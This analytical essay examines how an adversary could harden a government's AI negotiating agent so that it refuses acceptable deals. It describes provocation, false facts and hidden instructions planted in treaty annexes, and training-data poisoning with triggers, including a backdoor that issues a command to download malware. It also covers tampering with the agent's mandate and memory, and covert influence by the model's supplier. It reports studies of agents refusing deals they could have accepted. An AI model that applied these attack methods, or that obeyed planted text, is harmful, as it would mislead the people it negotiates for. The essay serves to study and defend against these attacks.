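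A version of GPT-4o-mini with no memory or opponent profiles reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but its economic score was 57.1, against 68.8 for the full agent. Some of the agreements were too vague to put into effect or broke the rules of the simulation. A hardline stance could therefore be difficult to spot, because an agent might keep agreeing to general principles while never accepting binding terms, and its government would see talks that seemed friendly and productive but led to no deal.

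### Stubbornness and mistakes in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy offers a richer setting. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They can form alliances, send private messages and break their promises. In 2022 Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with a program for strategic reasoning, competed successfully against people.

CICERO is useful here mainly because of its errors. In 2023 the researcher Filip Sondej published examples of it sticking to false claims. This looks like a hardline stance to the other side, since the agent repeats itself and arguments have no effect, but it comes from a mistaken belief. Suppose A's agent refuses 60 because it wrongly believes that B's troops still occupy a border town. If it accepts 60 after seeing proof that they have left, it was never unwilling to compromise. A provoked agent would refuse even with its facts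 right.

The two can be hard to separate when an agent also ignores the correction. A's government could rerun the agent with the right information and without B's messages. If the agent still refuses in most runs, neither the mistake nor those messages can be the main reason. If it usually accepts, the government could restore the messages to see whether they caused the refusals.

Diplomacy players threaten one another constantly, so the game ought to show how models react to threats. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts players' messages into eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. In games between people, players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building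 rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and players in a strong position may simply have more to talk about.

None of the eight tactics is a threat, an insult or an act of retaliation. A message such as "support me or I will attack you" would probably count as discussing a move, along with friendly proposals. The study therefore cannot show whether threats made anyone more stubborn. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a personality description in the prompt shifted a model's bargaining from cooperative to adversarial without retraining. But as with the greedy leader, the change came from the agent's own instructions, not from an opponent.

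Even a good study of threats in Diplomacy would need careful interpretation, because an agent that answers a threat by attacking may be playing well. One player's gain in the game is always another's loss, so two players can cooperate for a while but cannot both win. But in a crisis between A and B, both governments prefer a deal at 60 to war, so retaliation that loses them the deal is a mistake.

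### Is a machine harder to provoke than a person?

One could reasonably expect an AI agent to be harder to provoke than an ambassador, because it has no pride to wound or superiors to impress, and it doesn't get tired during long talks. If so, delegating to AI would reduce the danger of a negotiator being provoked into a hardline stance.

Some of the evidence supports this view. After each negotiation in the MIT competition, the agents rated how it had gone, including its fairness and the relationship. Among table negotiations that ended in a deal, ratings averaged about 5.7, and the difference between the coldest and warmest possible opponent changed them by only about 0.04 points. So agents that got a deal hardly marked down a rude opponent, though the rudest conversations may have ended without a deal and been left out of this comparison. Shah and colleagues found that models tended to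 start from extreme positions and settle on fixed points whatever the context or balance of power, while people adapted to the situation. A negotiator that responds so little to its opponent should be difficult to provoke, but it may already be rigid.

Curhan disagrees. He told MIT Sloan that the conventional wisdom appears to be wrong in holding that a robot is endlessly patient and that people may as well be rude to it. His evidence is that cold agents reached fewer deals. Payne's nuclear crisis games also suggest this, since the models backed down after only about a quarter of the threats they received. But neither study had people play the same games for comparison.

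*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several leading language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals, which other players often rejected, but they still earned the most. People and language models earned about the same, though the models traded more conservatively. However, an aggressive price is not an insult, so the study is more a test of greed than of provocation.

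None of these studies shows a model giving up something valuable to punish an opponent, as angry people do in laboratory experiments. That would be the most telling evidence that an AI negotiator can be provoked. Instead, the agents left, accommodated a greedy party or ignored the other side's manner. On this evidence, B could reasonably hope to end the talks by abusing A's agent, but would have little reason to expect the agent to stay and refuse 60.

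Even provoking an agent into ending the talks may be harder in a crisis than in a furniture sale. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. A buyer who walks away from a chair can get another for $120. If A's agent walks away and war follows, A can expect 50 instead of 60, and the loss would be in lives. An agent whose mandate spells this out should tolerate a lot of rudeness.

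Provocation also works badly for some adversaries. If B wants A's allies to blame A for the failure, a record full of B's insults would have the opposite effect. Bismarck avoided this problem because his edited telegram looked like a plain report of what had happened. A third state usually has no seat at the talks, so it has no chance to insult anyone there. Both B and the third state would do better with a method that neither A nor its allies could see.

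## Planting false facts and hidden instructions during the talks

Besides B's messages, A's agent would read all the draft treaties, maps, technical annexes and letters from mediators that the talks produce. Someone who wants the agent to refuse 60 could hide a false fact or an instruction in one of these documents, without insulting anybody.

An adversary can harden the agent's stance by planting a false fact, which the agent believes and then reasons from correctly. Suppose an annex on troop strengths falsely reports that B has used up its reserves. With accurate information, A would expect to get 60 from a war and lose 10 fighting it, so war is worth 50. If the annex convinces A's agent that A would get 75, war seems to be worth 65, and the agent, still following its mandate, turns down an offer of 60 that is better for A than war.

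The other way is prompt injection. The agent might still estimate that war is worth 50 but refuse an offer worth 60 because it is following an instruction hidden in the annex.

False facts and hidden instructions need different defences. A false troop count could fool an official as easily as a model, so A has to check it against an independent source. An official who saw a hidden instruction would ignore it, but might never see it, because a file can contain text that doesn't show on the page.

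### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

Most software keeps commands and data apart, so a spreadsheet can hold the word "delete" in a cell without deleting anything. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the system prompt, B's latest message and the annex as one stream of text. Developers add markers to show where each part came from and train models to give the system prompt priority. But models learn that priority from examples and can fail to apply it in unfamiliar cases.

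Hidden instructions are harder to guard against in negotiation because an agent should follow some of the instructions it finds in documents. A conference secretariat may ask delegations to number their amendments or reply by noon, and a useful agent would comply. The agent has to distinguish such requests from a planted instruction to reject certain paragraphs, which may look much the same.

Both kinds of attack worked in an early experiment. In *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), visitors at a public event haggled with ChatGPT over a used car. The model had information that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000, and it opened at $45,000. Visitors who invented defects got the price down to a few thousand dollars, in one case by repeating the same defect. Another visitor replaced the model's instructions with a new role and got the car for nothing.

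A third visitor also tried to override the instructions, apparently to get a lower price. The model took this as a request to stop and ended the negotiation. This is a rare recorded case of an injected instruction making talks fail, though it happened by accident and with a model now three years old. Schneider and colleagues had also typed the seller's instructions into the same chat the visitors used, so the model had little basis for telling those instructions from the visitors' messages.

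Newer models resist planted orders much better, but perhaps not planted falsehoods. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on synthetic documents containing several kinds of attack. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30 per cent of the time, and attempts to falsify information always succeeded. Overrides never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, and three other kinds of attack worked at most 5 per cent of the time. But the average success rate across all the attacks on it was 10.7 per cent, so falsification probably still worked fairly often. This makes sense because a model can recognise an order by its form but needs other information to check a claim.

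### Microsoft's coffee bean market

The most detailed test of false claims in live bargaining comes from Microsoft Research. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) set up a market with one buyer and one seller. (This is Tyler Payne, not the strategist who ran the nuclear crisis games.) The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off. At $5, for instance, the buyer could spend its $30 on six beans worth $48 to it. The seller would end up with $30 and four beans, worth $46 in all, up from $40. The agents had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away.

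When GPT-5 played both sides without any special strategy, all 1,000 games ended in deals that benefited both. The researchers then had a language model invent about 30,000 bargaining strategies, about 12 from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as remote from coffee as Soviet history. Some buyers claimed that an international treaty capped the price at $2 per bean. A seller that accepted this price for all ten beans would be left with $20, half of what it started with. Other buyers announced a climate emergency that would make the beans worthless, or said that their payment software could not go any higher.

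Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sold at a loss in 17.1 per cent of games, GPT-5 in 0.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent. These are averages over many strategies, most of which must have failed against the two stronger models. An adversary who could rehearse against a copy of A's agent would use only the strategies that had worked. Huang and colleagues call some strategies reliable but give no success rates for individual ones, so it is unclear how much rehearsal would help.

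The sellers coped well with familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers, often naming the tactic in their private reasoning. Huang and colleagues say the sellers also resisted appeals to authority, but Microsoft's summary of a companion benchmark lists such appeals among the tactics that work on AI agents. Huang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that developers train and test models mainly against tricks that work on people, which leaves the models unprepared for claims no person would take seriously. If they are right, AI adds a danger that human negotiators don't face. An ambassador told of an invented treaty would ask the ministry's lawyers, who would say that it does not exist.

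An AI agent can use that defence too. A could give its agent a list of the treaties in force and tell it to disregard any others. But A would have to anticipate false claims about treaties, and the next false claim might be about payment software.

### How often leading models obey hidden instructions

The coffee buyers lied but did not hide instructions in their messages. Microsoft had tested that tactic, known as prompt injection, earlier in a larger simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o and two small open models were highly vulnerable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune". But when the researchers connected many agents in a network, even GPT-5 struggled. A single malicious message passed through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes. A ministry that used one agent to summarise annexes, another to draft replies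 and a third to bargain would need all three to resist prompt injection.

More recent measurements vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of AI risks that includes hidden instructions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 94.3 per cent for the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models came close behind Gemini, and models with openly available weights generally did worse than closed ones. This may leave foreign ministries with an awkward choice, because open models are the ones they can run on their own computers without sending secrets to a company.

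The best models have become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, and *INFUSE* (2026) judged an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks successful across a mix of old and new models.

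Long negotiations probably favour the attacker. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 commercial models with single hostile prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a request after each refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7 per cent for single prompts and 24.7 per cent for conversations. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it was 3.6 and 16.2 per cent. For three Amazon models, the rate was lower in conversations. The attackers were trying to get forbidden content such as hate speech, so the figures do not carry over directly to planted documents. But B sees a reply from A's agent in every round, so it could adjust its approach in the same way.

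Another reason for caution is that refusing a deal looks harmless. The Decoder describes two layers of protection that Anthropic puts around Claude in some products. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the model carries them out. With both on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without them, the success rate against Opus 5 was 3.7 per cent. The second layer is suited to stopping an attack that tells the model to send someone a password, but it would probably not stop one that tells it to decline an offer, because declining offers is part of a negotiator's job. A would then depend on the scanner and the model itself.

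### Bad deals accepted, not good deals refused

All these bargaining experiments tested whether agents gave away too much. Microsoft recorded a failure only when an agent took a deal worse than walking away. A seller persuaded by a false claim to reject $6 a bean and leave would have kept its initial $40 and counted as unharmed. The researchers could count the refusals of offers above $4 a bean in their existing games, but the buyers' strategies were meant to get low prices, so there might be few such offers.

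No published study appears to have planted a false fact or an instruction to make an agent refuse deals it should accept. The closest study, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), tests sabotage by an ordinary participant. It adapts the six-party game in which Abdelnabi and colleagues had tested a saboteur. In the new version, five parties negotiate a project over up to 15 rounds, and a proposal passes if four accept it. One party secretly wants the talks to fail and pretends to be bargaining on principle. Every game has at least seven deals that meet the other four parties' minimum terms, so those four can always reach a deal without the saboteur if none of them holds out.

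With no help in judging whom to trust, teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached agreement in 47 per cent of games and teams of Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5 per cent. Two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard, and these agents rejected between 72 and 81 per cent of the proposals that met their own minimum. Many talks failed when a single hard bargainer voted down a deal that every honest party could have accepted. Some agents reasoned that the proposal would fail whatever they did because the saboteur would reject it, but their own votes were decisive.

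This hardline stance appeared in games with a covert saboteur, but Sarker and colleagues cannot show that the saboteur caused it. All the main games included one, so we don't know how often the same agents would have failed to reach agreement without it. The hard bargainers were also instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. Results varied greatly by model, too. DeepSeek V4 Flash agents reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of games against a saboteur running the same model, almost never by accepting less than their minimum.

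The experiment included a rough test of planted information. In most versions, each agent had a private score for how far to trust each of the others. Agents accepted between 46 and 58 per cent of acceptable offers from parties they trusted, but only between 19 and 42 per cent of those from parties they distrusted. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers and told the agents to rely on them, the rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate without scores. The researchers did not test giving low scores only to the honest parties, as an adversary trying to wreck the talks would.

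### An experiment that would test it

The missing experiment would give A's agent the same mandate with and without an attack and count how often the agent refused acceptable offers. The mandate would value war at 50 and include the ministry's reasoning, so that new evidence could reasonably change the figure. A fixed program would play B and make the same offers in every run, rising from 52 to a final 60, after which no more talks would be possible. Only one annex would differ between runs. It would be accurate, or it would contain a false fact, an injected instruction or an irrelevant passage of the same length.

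The main result would be the share of runs in which the agent refused the last offer. Earlier refusals mean less, because an agent that turns down 55 and then accepts 60 has only bargained firmly.

The runs with an accurate annex are essential because some models refuse good deals without any attack. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini, the seller, could accept as little as about 31 and the buyer could pay up to about 52. GPT-4o-mini opened at 90, refused to lower its price, and ended the talks after a single counter-offer. If a researcher had planted a false fact in that negotiation, the refusal would have looked like a successful attack.

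The experiment would need about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting an attack that raised the agent's refusals of 60 from 10 to 20 per cent of runs. That many runs would be cheap with AI agents. Using human negotiators as well would cost more, but it would show whether a false annex fools a model more often than it fools a diplomat.

Two additions would make the results more useful to a government. Researchers could give the agent a mandate that forbids it to change the figure of 50 without asking a minister. If false facts then stopped working, A would have a simple defence. Researchers could also test matching attacks designed to make the agent accept 45, and compare hardening with softening in the same negotiation.

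### Is it easier to harden an agent or to soften it?

Without that comparison, there are good arguments on both sides. The first argument for hardening is that accepting 45 would break the mandate's limit, while refusing 60 breaks no rule and may look prudent to anyone reviewing the refusal.

Even a failed attack may harden an agent's stance. If A's agent notices an injected instruction in B's annex, it may reasonably conclude that B is negotiating in bad faith and break off the talks. A third state that could plant such an instruction in B's documents would then benefit whether or not the agent obeyed it. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the companion to the coffee bean study, offers slight support for this. Its agents sometimes refused to deal with AI sellers that were trying to manipulate them, and most refused these sellers more often than they refused AI agents using similar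 tactics to arrange a meeting. Those refusals may well have been right, though, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many good deals the agents lost by refusing.

The measures a government takes to keep its agent from softening could also help an adversary who wants the agent to refuse offers. Telling an agent to suspect every concession and treat surprising claims as tricks should protect it from invented treaties, but could also lead it to dismiss a genuine offer as a trap.

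However, developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, and this shows in how they bargain. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models bought products from an AI seller on behalf of users. They almost always reached a deal, usually close to the highest price the user would pay. Instructing them to fight for the user helped only a little. In an earlier Microsoft Research simulation, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93 per cent of the time. An adversary who wanted such an agent to refuse 60 would have to overcome this strong tendency to accept.

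Pressure from the other side seems to push models further in that direction. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested AI buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused to budge. On a measure of how well the buyer bargained, GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 against the begging seller, 0.14 against the insulting one and 0.02 against the stubborn one. The sellers may have differed in price as well as manner, but the results show little sign that the buyer took a harder line.

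A hardening attack also has to work on every new offer, whereas a softening attack on an agent that can sign has to work only once. Suppose text planted in B's documents gives A's agent a 70 per cent chance of refusing each offer, and B makes five. If the refusals were independent, the agent would refuse all five only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). A softening attack with a 5 per cent chance in each round would work at least once in five rounds 23 per cent of the time. In practice the refusals would not be independent, because the agent sees the same planted text throughout, and a false belief that nobody corrects could produce the same refusal every time. A single lapse by the agent is also seldom final in diplomacy, because ministers read a treaty before signing it.

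Current evidence suggests that in commerce, where agents often close deals themselves, softening the other side's agent is easier than hardening it. The gap is smaller in diplomacy. If an adversary wants a leading model to take a hard line, planting a false fact seems more likely to work than injecting an instruction, because models have become good at ignoring instructions in documents, while a believable falsehood gives them a real reason to refuse.

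The government's choice of model may matter more than either attack. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), 15 agents played 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and the other was told to keep as much of its $100 as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much it gave away, and which agent was asking explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. The rules forbade threats and deception, so the study provides little evidence about false facts. The holder also always did better by refusing.

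Changing the model had a far larger effect than changing the message. After Sadab and colleagues trained one small model on persuasive conversations, the share of its money that it gave away rose from 12 to 84 per cent. After they trained another on 842 replies by agents that had kept all their money, the share it gave away fell from 95 to 1 per cent.

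## Tampering with the AI before the talks begin

If changing the model matters more than changing the message, an adversary may do better to tamper with A's agent before the talks begin. It could plant material in the model's training data or in the sources it consults, break into the system that stores the agent's mandate and memory, or influence the company that supplies the model. None of this requires taking part in the talks, so a third state could attempt it as easily as B.

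At a Harvard panel in February 2026, Bruce Schneier said that any AI system making recommendations to a government "will be hacked". According to Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, he added that Russian attacks were already deliberately manipulating AI training data. His first claim is a prediction, but researchers have tested something close to the second and disagree about the results.

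### Planting material on the web

A model can pick up planted text during pretraining, the first stage of its training, which uses text copied from the web. It can also pick up planted text later, when it searches the web or a ministry's database before answering. Text planted for pretraining has no effect until the next model comes out, usually months later, and the adversary can't know what crisis A will face by then. Text planted in a source the model searches can reach it the same day, but A can keep it out by blocking the site.

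Almost anyone can try to poison the data an AI is trained on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that attackers could use public discussion pages to put text on other people's websites, where developers will collect it for training. They also devised a way to estimate how much of that text would get through the developers' filters.

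The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that spread pro-Kremlin claims. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new multilingual model, and apparently aimed mainly to flood training data rather than to reach human readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project call this tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for "large language model".

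NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the tactic worked. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The test covered 15 false narratives, and the chatbots included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Grok (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*).

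Seven weeks later, an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), reported a much lower figure. It gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those answers used them to support a falsehood. In an informal check published by UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

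The choice of prompts probably explains some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and did not publish the full set or separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. Their own prompts included three claims the press had already widely debunked, which made it easier for the chatbots to do well.

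All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is so scarce that a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda. The website Riddle compared the two studies and argues that data voids make them compatible.

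Data voids are a small problem for ordinary users, who seldom ask about poorly covered topics, but a larger one for a foreign ministry. An agent preparing for talks on a ceasefire line may need to know who holds a particular village, or whether B's militia shelled it last night, and few reliable sources may have covered either. An adversary could pick one of these questions and publish the only detailed account. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim said there were "conflicting reports". Conflicting reports of a ceasefire violation might be enough to make A's agent wary of an offer of 60, even if it didn't believe the adversary's account.

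Neither study separated what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching, so neither confirms Schneier's claim about training data. Both studies also tested false statements of fact, not advice on whether to accept an offer. Someone who plants a web page can largely control what it claims but has little control over whether the agent finds it or how much it changes the agent's position.

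### How many documents an attacker needs

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents, rather than millions of articles, to tamper with a model during pretraining. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models in four sizes, mixing in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

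The number of poisoned documents needed to plant the trigger stayed about the same for larger models, even though larger models train on more clean text. In the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the trigger would still work after the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using small agents that type commands into a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted response was a command to download and run an attacker's program. Given 32 tries at each task, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7 per cent of tasks, and the smallest did so on 13.1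 per cent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

This attack required far more poisoned text, 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or about 500,000 documents. The Pravda network published seven times as many articles in 2024, but leading models train on much more text than these small models did. Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger made of unusual characters, which was less effective. In one series of runs, its success rate was 20 per cent with the full amount of poison and 1.4 per cent with 2,500 poisoned documents.

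### From a planted response to a planted stance

A hardline agent has to refuse offers that nobody foresaw when planting the documents, whereas gibberish and a fixed command are the same every time. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether an attacker could plant behaviour as durably if it were more than a memorised string.

Researchers have planted simple attitudes in AI models. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples, added after pretraining, were enough to make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If the phrase were the name of B's president, an agent poisoned this way might judge B's proposals more harshly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also lists earlier work on ideological manipulation and "propaganda-as-a-service".

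No published study appears to have planted a hidden bargaining stance that takes effect only when a particular subject comes up. An adversary would want A's agent to bargain normally until then, because an agent that refused everything would fail its first rehearsal. The closest example is a small model that Sadab and colleagues trained to hold on to its money, but they did this openly, and the model became stubborn in general.

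Hu and colleagues' results suggest how someone might try. Some of their poisoned documents showed sample conversations in which the trigger led to the command, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of tasks with the prose documents and 3.2 per cent with the conversations. They say this may be because the model learns a belief from the prose, which it can then act on in situations the documents never described.

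An adversary might therefore publish thousands of articles claiming that experienced negotiators never accept a border east of a certain river. The river's name would be the trigger, and A's own officials would mention it whenever they discussed the talks. Nobody has tested this, and the model's other training data about compromise might outweigh the articles.

### Breaking into the mandate and the memory

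An intruder who gets into the system that runs A's agent can change its stance without any training, because the mandate is just text. Suppose the mandate lists the value of war to A as 50, and the intruder changes the figure to 72. B will never let A have more than 70, so the agent will refuse every offer B is willing to make. Its reasoning will look sound to anyone who doesn't check the figure.

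The intruder has to set the number above the most that B would concede. If it wrote 65, B might give in and offer 66, and the tampering would have won A a better deal. If B is the intruder, it knows its own limit and can set the number just above it. A third state would have to guess, and a number high enough to be safe, such as 95, would be easier for A's officials to notice. Even so, no other method gives an adversary such precise control over the agent's stance.

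Changing an agent's objective could also do more damage than arguing with it. An argument has to overcome the agent's mandate, and B's next message may undo its effect. An agent with a new objective applies it to every offer and uses all its skill to pursue it. In League and Dawson's wargame, for example, the players used nuclear weapons after Red received a new goal. An agent with a changed objective may even treat good arguments for compromise as pressure it should resist. A's officials will also find nothing suspicious if they reread the messages between the two sides.

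An intruder could also tamper with the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. If the intruder added a note that B broke a promise in March, the agent would rely on it as part of its own record. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared hidden attacks on different parts of an agent's workflow and found that attacks on memory lasted longest. Many of the attacks it compared did not impair the agent's performance on its normal tasks.

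AI has made it cheaper to break into computer networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened test network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test was run with safeguards disabled and no human defenders, and a setup error gave the model a better starting position than intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

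A foreign ministry might be much harder to break into, especially if it keeps its mandates on a network with no internet connection. An intelligence service could spend months getting in, or recruit an insider who already has access. Once inside, though, it could wait until the night before the talks and change the figure in seconds.

A's officials can easily check the mandate for tampering by keeping a signed copy somewhere else and comparing it with the agent's version before every session. This works less well for the agent's memory, which is supposed to change, so someone would have to check new entries against the record of the talks.

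### Influencing the supplier

A supplier can change a model without breaking into anything. The person responsible might be an executive, an employee with access to the training process, or an official of a government that can pressure the company. They could use fine-tuning, which is further training on a finished model and can take days instead of months.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment called BadAgent, which used fine-tuning to plant hidden responses in small agents. When an agent saw a trigger, it would download a harmful program or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attacks worked more than 85 per cent of the time, and further training on clean data generally failed to remove the hidden responses. BadAgent used no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half the fine-tuning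 data, a share that a supplier could arrange but someone posting on the web could not.

A supplier could therefore shape an agent's general behaviour quite precisely. Choosing the right degree of stubbornness would be harder, because the supplier would usually know neither A's mandate nor B's limit. Without a trigger, the change would also affect every other customer, any of whom might notice it.

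The danger is greater if A and B use the same model. Suppose a supplier makes the model hold out for 11 points more than its mandate requires. A's agent then insists on at least 61 points and B's on at least 41. That adds up to 102, and only 100 are available, so the agents can't reach a deal. Neither agent looks extreme, and each government would probably blame the other side's agent.

In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published a report urging a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. They warn that these models may acquire functions that conventional security tests would miss. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says the report followed a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

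This is an American view, and not everyone accepts its reasoning. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific risks and suspects that any AI system might have hard-to-detect flaws. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the State Department has accused Chinese models of advancing Beijing's narratives, and that China's embassy in London rejected the accusation as baseless and malicious.

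Even if the State Department is right, a slant towards Beijing would be more likely to make A's agent give way in a dispute with China than take a hardline stance. A foreign supplier could plausibly harden the agent's stance when the supplier's home country is outside the talks and would lose from a settlement. Other governments have the same reason for concern about American models.

Money might influence a supplier even without a government order. At the Harvard panel, Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warned that American AI companies might accept advertising money from foreign adversaries. Users probably could not see how the money affected the answers. But an advertiser would have much less control over a negotiating stance than someone who could retrain the model.

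A customer can check the model it receives only to a limited extent. DoorDash told the House investigators that it verifies model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the file. This reveals tampering after the model's release, but the code would still match if the maker had compromised the model beforehand.

### Would a government's own model be safer?

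Schneier guesses that governments will build their own AI for sensitive negotiations. He gave the example of Apertus, a model from Switzerland's national computing centre. A national model would involve no foreign supplier or advertisers. If the government kept it secret, adversaries could not rehearse against a copy.

The government could also choose the training data. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, partly because of the Pravda network and partly because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. As far as they knew, nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

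But few governments have enough text of their own to train a capable model, so most would still depend on the web. This dependence is a particular problem for languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that state media supply a substantial share of the web data in several of these languages, reaching 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. Filtering it out would leave a model with noticeably less to learn from.

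A "national" model may also be built on a foreign one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on relations with China, reports that developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Anysphere released its Composer 2 model and only later disclosed that it was based on a model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). A ministry that orders a model from a contractor could also find out later that it was built on a foreign one, and any hidden response in the original model might survive the contractor's training.

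Building a national model does not protect the mandate, because an intruder who changes 50 to 72 in it gets the same result whoever trained the model. It would also give more of A's own officials and contractors access to the training, which would help a faction that wanted the talks to fail. A government with a limited budget should therefore secure the mandate and memory first, since that costs far less than training a model and blocks the most precise form of tampering.

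## Whether human diplomats would notice and correct the change

Suppose an adversary has made A's agent more hardline, and it now recommends refusing 60. Many diplomats would say that a person will review the recommendation, and that no deal binds A until its government approves it and, often, its parliament ratifies it. Mahvash Siddiqui similarly argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that strategic judgement must remain a human responsibility, with AI as an assistant.

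Lawyers, ministers and legislators all see a treaty before it takes effect, so they can catch an agent's excessive concessions. But if the agent refuses an offer, they have no treaty to review. The offer may be recorded only in a log, and the minister who would have accepted it may never learn that B made it.

The need for ratification can make a bad refusal look reasonable. Pozniak and Sania (2026) note in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the need for approval at home limits what diplomats can agree to. A's agent could therefore advise against 60 on the grounds that parliament would never pass it. Such a claim is sometimes true, and an official cannot easily check it because parliament votes only on signed deals.

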